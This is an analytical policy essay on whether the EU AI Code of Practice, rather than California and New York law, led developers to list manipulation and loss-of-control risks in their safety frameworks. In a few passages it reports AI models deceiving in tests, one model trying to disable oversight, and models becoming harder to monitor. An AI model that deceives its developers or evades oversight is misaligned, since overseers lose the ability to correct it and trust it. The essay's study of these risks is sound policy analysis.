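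The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report from the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

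The AI Office's first questions relate to two of the Code's four risks, cyber offence and loss of control. This is understandable, because it had recent, well-documented incidents to investigate. Similar incidents would be harder to find for manipulation, since a successful influence campaign may have no obvious victim and involve no break-in for a company to notice.

Some of the questions could still expose a gap in a company's work on manipulation. To answer in full, a company would have to disclose if no outside evaluator had tested its model's persuasiveness, and explain what its monitoring looks for. How much the AI Office learns depends on how precisely it worded the questions, and the letters do not appear to be public.

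### Whether signing made a difference

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly received requests even though they had signed every chapter of the Code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them. Signatories have more opportunities for such dialogue, so signing may have spared some of them a request, but the Commission hasn't said which companies it left out or why their dialogue was sufficient.

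The Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. So far there is no public evidence that Meta, which refused to sign, has received more requests than the signatories. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, are known to have faced follow-up questions, most likely because of the July incidents. Meta also had an incident, which Borak mentions as part of the background to the requests, but reports of the follow-up questions do not name Meta.

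The requests are also only a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). They can't have caused Microsoft, Meta and xAI to change their lists of risks, because the companies made those changes in February, April and June 2026, before the Commission had used any of its powers. The companies may have acted in anticipation of enforcement.

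### The signatories' taskforce

The AI Office also influences companies through the taskforce of signatories it chairs. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it presented ways to analyse how people use a model after release, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This information can "complement pre-deployment evaluations" and help companies assess systemic risks.

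This matters for manipulation because OpenAI had argued two months earlier that monitoring might address the risk better than testing beforehand. The AI Office seems to agree that monitoring is valuable, but if monitoring is meant to complement testing, companies still have to test.

The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little to the existing danger. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

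A loosely written clause could make a manipulation tier much weaker. Suppose a company promised to hold back any model that was more persuasive than a professional campaigner. Once a rival released such a model, the company could argue that voters were already exposed to that level of persuasion and release its own. But the second model could still add a lot of risk, for example if it were cheaper or reached hundreds of millions of people through an existing app. The AI Office's position makes this argument harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

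### Guidance on reading the Code

The Commission has also begun to publish detailed work on what the Code's commitments mean. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. A signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance that the process works. It must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

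The study covers how companies organise their work on risks, not which risks they assess, so it doesn't settle what counts as manipulation or loss of control. Commitment 8 is still relevant to a company that has only added a heading for manipulation to its framework. If the AI Office asked who was responsible for the manipulation risk and what resources that person had, an answer of "nobody" or "one part-time researcher" would be more informative than the framework's definition.

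The study's method could also help with the unclear parts of the list. It involves reading the Code's text according to its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, while taking into account the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which holds that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. *Effet utile* supports a strict reading of "measurable" in Measure 4.1, because a rule that accepted vague tiers would do very little. A company could answer that precise limits are disproportionate while the science of manipulation is at such an early stage. That might justify a provisional number, but it is a poor argument for having no tier at all.

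Even a precise tier leaves a company many choices about how to test. Martino Lena argues that developers present some of these choices as technical when they are judgements about which mistakes are worse. For example, when OpenAI tested the capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, it cautiously counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. A company that counted refusals as failures in a manipulation test could rate a very persuasive model as harmless because it declined to write propaganda, even though a determined user might get round the refusal.

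Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, so that the AI Office could compare them. Companies would have to explain their decisions but could still decide as they liked. For manipulation, this would be a modest improvement, since it would make weak tests easier to spot but would not set a minimum standard.

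### The Summer 2026 index

Outside reviewers also assessed companies' safety work shortly before enforcement began. In the July edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine developers from A to F on 37 indicators. The table shows the results for the six American and European companies and the parts of the Code each has signed.

| Company | Chapters signed | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
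|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | All three | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | All three (Google) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | None | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Safety and Security | F | D- | D |
| Mistral | All three | F | F | F |

The grades don't closely match which companies signed the Code. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited its framework with giving more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats. Mistral signed the whole Code but finished last and still had not published a full framework. The three leading companies all signed, but they were among the first to write frameworks and probably would have led without the Code.

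The index is only a rough guide to how many risks a company covers. Risk identification is one of four indicators in the safety-framework grade, and the experts could weight the indicators freely, so adding manipulation to a list of risks might barely change a company's result. The institute mentioned Google DeepMind's coverage of manipulation and misalignment as progress. But it urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and told Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

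The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do, the kind of clause the AI Office warned the taskforce about that same month.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute described "gaping holes" in its evaluations, including a lack of data on automated AI R&D, and found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, almost four weeks before xAI's framework with all four of the Code's risks took effect, so the grade probably doesn't reflect the longer list. The longer list would not have answered either criticism, because it came without new test results or published thresholds.

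## Other explanations for the wider risk lists

California and New York both passed laws on AI safety frameworks in 2025, the year the Code came out. Both laws cover loss of control, but neither covers manipulation. A company that added manipulation to its risk list was therefore probably responding to the Code or to its own research, while a company that added only loss of control could have had several other reasons.

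### What the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

The law's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), starts with the scale of the harm. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

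1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. The original version dealt with "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

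The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks. That is very nearly right, but only New York's law requires developers to describe their methods "in detail".

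| | The Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Attacks or accidents that a model enables | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by people using a model | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
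| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Not covered as a separate risk |
| Minimum harm | None stated | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

Apart from manipulation, the Code and the state laws differ most on cyberattacks. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in a power grid and then carried out the attack itself, the Code's definition would cover the risk but the state definition probably wouldn't. A company that followed only the state laws could therefore have a narrower cyber domain than most companies already had in early 2025.

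Both the European and the American texts cover loss of control, although the American texts do so only if it leads to a disaster. The state laws also require developers to report some incidents where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, which gives companies another reason to look for such behaviour.

Some manipulation could fall under the state definition indirectly. A model might run a billion-dollar fraud by itself, which would count as "theft by false pretense", or persuade an employee to help it escape. But if a government used a model to swing an election, the government would be directing the model, and the damage would be to democracy rather than to life or property. New York also excludes losses in share value, so a stock market panic would not count merely because it made investors poorer.

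Manipulation could enter a framework written for California through a clause in SB 53 that requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "international standards" and "industry-consensus best practices". METR quotes this clause in its example framework, which combines the Code's four risks with California's requirements. A company could treat the Code as one of these standards and add manipulation on that basis. The Code would then still be the source of the idea, even if the company added it because of California law.

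The state laws could also discourage companies from being precise about manipulation. Both require a large developer to comply with its own framework, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lawyer might therefore advise against publishing a manipulation threshold that no American law requires. The legal risk may be small, because both laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks and might not make a promise about manipulation enforceable.

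### Manipulation as a test

Only the Code names manipulation as a risk, so checking whether a company's framework includes it can help separate the Code's influence from that of the state laws. The table shows the results of this test for the four companies and Google DeepMind, in order of date.

| Date | Company and chapters signed | Loss of control | Manipulation | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
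| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind (all three, through Google) | Already covered as misalignment | Added | The Code or its own research |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI (safety only) | Already covered | Not added | American law |
| February 2026 | Microsoft (all three) | Added | Added | The Code for manipulation; unclear for loss of control |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta (none) | Added | Not added | American law or another cause |
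| 30 June 2026 | xAI (safety only) | Already covered | Added | The Code |
| No new version by December 2026 | Amazon (all three) | Not added | Not added | Neither |

xAI gives the clearest result, because it revised its framework for each set of rules in turn. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company updated two days before California's law took effect, left manipulation out. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) included it and credited the Code. A general rise in concern about AI could explain a longer list, but it would not explain why the addition came with the European revision and not the Californian one.

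Microsoft's revision seems to combine the two influences. Its change log cites the Code and both state laws, but neither version of New York's law can account for the addition of manipulation. Microsoft also promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, which closely matches a deadline in California's SB 53. So Microsoft probably took manipulation from the Code and the publishing deadline from SB 53.

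California also requires a large developer to publish a justification for each material change within those 30 days. If companies give full justifications, future revisions should be easier to explain.

Google DeepMind added its manipulation level a week before California enacted SB 53. The company's own research is a serious alternative explanation to the Code. It was still using that research in March 2026, when it said that its manipulation evaluations were the foundation for tests of models including Gemini 3 Pro. A company that only wanted to satisfy a regulator could have stopped at a definition, as xAI did.

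Meta added loss of control but not manipulation, as one would expect from a company responding to American law. Its April framework also resembles California's law in automatically covering models trained with at least 10^26 operations, almost exactly the law's threshold, and in protecting employees who report violations. However, Microsoft was already using 10^26 in February 2025, before either state had passed its law, so the number may have been common in the industry. Meta also published the framework three months after SB 53 took effect, which makes the deadline a less convincing explanation.

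Amazon fits neither prediction. Neither the Code nor California's law has visibly changed the risks Amazon lists, possibly because its models are below the relevant computing thresholds.

### How much five companies can show

Three of the five companies added manipulation, and the one that refused to sign the Code did not. This is only weak evidence that the Code had an effect, because it could easily happen by chance. If signing had no effect and the company that refused was equally likely to be any of the five, there would be a 40% chance (2 ÷ 5) that it was one of the two that left manipulation out. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code and cover manipulation in their compliance documents, lowers the figure only to about 29% (2 ÷ 7).

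Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the companies as independent. xAI appears to have taken its definition of manipulation from Google DeepMind, so xAI's addition partly depended on Google DeepMind's. A simple count also gives xAI's one-sentence definition the same weight as Google DeepMind's studies with human participants.

If a company adds manipulation to its risk list, that is fairly good evidence that the Code had some influence, especially when the company says so. Leaving manipulation out is weak evidence that American law led to the rest of the list, because several other causes would also explain why a company added loss of control and nothing else.

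xAI's successive revisions are therefore more informative than the comparison between companies. The company, its owner and its main product stayed broadly the same between December and June, while the rules it was writing for changed. This removes many of the differences that make it hard to compare, say, Microsoft with Meta. However, xAI is only one company, and its models also improved during those six months.

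### The industry's own list

Another possible cause is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. On 18 June 2025, three weeks before the final Code, it published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of the risks its members covered. The survey found an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior". The last includes models that pursue aims their developers did not intend and models that rapidly improve themselves.

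Manipulation was not among them. The forum's criteria for choosing risks closely resemble Meta's. The forum added that governments generally recognise the risks in these frameworks, whereas cultural differences may affect how people see other risks. Microsoft had given a similar reason in February 2025 for leaving out risks that depend heavily on local laws and norms.

The forum's list therefore can't explain why companies added manipulation, but it could explain why they, and Meta in particular, added loss of control. By June 2025, each of the other five members had at least one domain covering autonomy, AI research or misalignment, while Meta had none. Meta may have added loss of control partly to catch up, and this explanation fits the evidence about as well as the one based on American law.

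For Microsoft, the forum is a weaker explanation. Microsoft's 2026 framework cites the forum's report, but the company had covered advanced autonomy since 2025. Its definition of loss of control also follows the Code's wording rather than the forum's.

xAI also once cited the forum. In December 2025 it listed the forum's best practices, such as methods for adversarial testing, among the standards it consulted. The matching sentence in the June 2026 version names two other standards but not the forum.

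### More capable models

Companies might also have added risks because their models had become more dangerous. Axios made this connection in its report on Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, noting that some recent models had plotted and used deception in test scenarios. Such results would give any developer a reason to take loss of control more seriously, whether or not it had signed the Code.

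This is a strong explanation for why developers added loss of control to their lists. Meta, for example, was about to release a much more capable model when it changed its list, and its outside testers found that the model tried to disable oversight in some scenarios. Meta would have had good reason to plan for that risk even if no government had asked.

Growing capability is a less convincing explanation for why companies added manipulation. If more persuasive models were the main cause, the companies with the strongest models should have added the risk at about the same time. But OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025, and Meta left manipulation out a year later. Capability could still be the main cause if companies respond to what they can measure and loss of control had better tests. This is plausible, but Microsoft added both manipulation and loss of control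 in the same month without having published a test for either.

The Code may also have had more effect because models had improved, since a company is more likely to pay for a manipulation study if it thinks its model could persuade people.

### New strategies

A developer's new strategy could change its framework even if the risks and the laws stayed the same. Meta is the most likely example. It used to release its Llama models openly, but it launched Muse Spark in its own app. Its new framework relies partly on monitoring models in use, which would have made much less sense for Llama.

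This helps to explain how Meta defined loss of control, but it doesn't fully explain why Meta added it to its risk list. The company could have changed its release strategy and kept its old list.

Less evidence supports this explanation for Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft's change log and xAI's footnotes refer to regulation, not to new leaders or plans. xAI's longer list also does not appear to have been part of a broader turn towards safety, given that the company fell in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A change of leadership could still have influenced any of these companies without its framework showing it.

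### Drafts and expectations

The Code could have influenced companies before anyone signed it. Manipulation had been on its list since November 2024. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template based on the third draft, had sections on all four risks and was available in English, French and Chinese. Any company that wanted to prepare early could follow it before July 2025.

Few companies seem to have done so. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. Two drafts of the Code had listed manipulation by then, but the company did not add it until September. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI also left manipulation out of their frameworks that February.

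Developers had a good reason to wait, because the drafts were still changing. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* used large-scale manipulation as an example of how much the text left to a provider's own judgement. A company that wrote a threshold in February might have had to rewrite it in July. The drafts probably influenced Google DeepMind's later work, but they had little visible effect on published lists before the Code was final.

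If the drafts did persuade a company to widen its risk list, the change should still be credited to the Code, but not to the company's signing it. The distinction matters for Meta, which did not sign but could read the list as easily as any signatory. Meta did not copy the entry on manipulation, though it had over a year to do so.

Companies could also anticipate the American rules and add loss of control to their risk lists before California's or New York's law took effect. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. New York lawmakers introduced the amendment to the RAISE Act on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so Microsoft could have read California's definition in both SB 53 and the amendment before its February revision.

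But the American pressure was less certain than the list of dates suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that wanted to remove regulation it saw as a burden on innovation, while the states kept passing laws. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws. Cooley points out that these laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. Still, a company that expected them to disappear might have done only the minimum to comply.

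### Whether companies signed what they already planned to do

Companies chose whether to sign the Code, so some may have committed to work they already planned to do. This self-selection would make the Code look more influential than it was. It could account for much of Google DeepMind's change, since the company was already studying manipulation.

The explanation that companies had planned to cover manipulation all along fits xAI poorly. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the Code, and it then published two frameworks that did not cover manipulation. If it had already planned to cover the risk, it would probably have at least defined it in one of them. Microsoft also gave no public sign before the Code that it meant to add manipulation.

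Neither xAI nor Meta publicly gave the list of four risks as a reason for its decision about signing, which also counts against self-selection on this point. If companies signed or refused mainly for other reasons, their choice is weaker evidence of whether they already wanted to work on manipulation.

Self-selection could still affect how well a company follows the Code. A company might sign because it expects to meet a requirement with little effort, for instance by adding a heading and promising further research. It would then have changed its list because of the Code without accepting much of a burden. The thin entries on manipulation at Microsoft and xAI are consistent with this.

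### The reach of EU rules

Companies outside Europe often follow EU rules more widely than they have to, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that this happens when the EU market is too valuable to leave and selling one strict version of a product everywhere is cheaper than making separate versions. Bradford distinguishes between companies that adopt EU rules worldwide and foreign governments that copy them into their own laws.

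The companies are American, but EU law applies to them directly when they sell models in Europe. Adding manipulation to their risk lists for European customers would be ordinary compliance. It would be a Brussels effect only if the same tests and safeguards also protected people elsewhere.

Tests are likely to spread in this way because a company usually trains one model for many countries. If it measures how persuasive the model is before a European release, the result also applies to American users. Safeguards are easier to vary by region. A company could, for example, block political persuasion for accounts in the EU and allow it elsewhere.

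A company can easily put its EU commitments in a separate document. Microsoft and xAI cover manipulation in the same framework they use for American law, so the EU's list has at least reached their general policies. OpenAI covers it only in its separate compliance document, which suggests a narrower effect, although OpenAI could still apply any resulting manipulation test to all its users.

There is little sign that the EU's full list has influenced American lawmakers. California enacted SB 53 more than two months after the final Code came out and still left manipulation out of its definition. When New York revised its law the following spring, it copied California.
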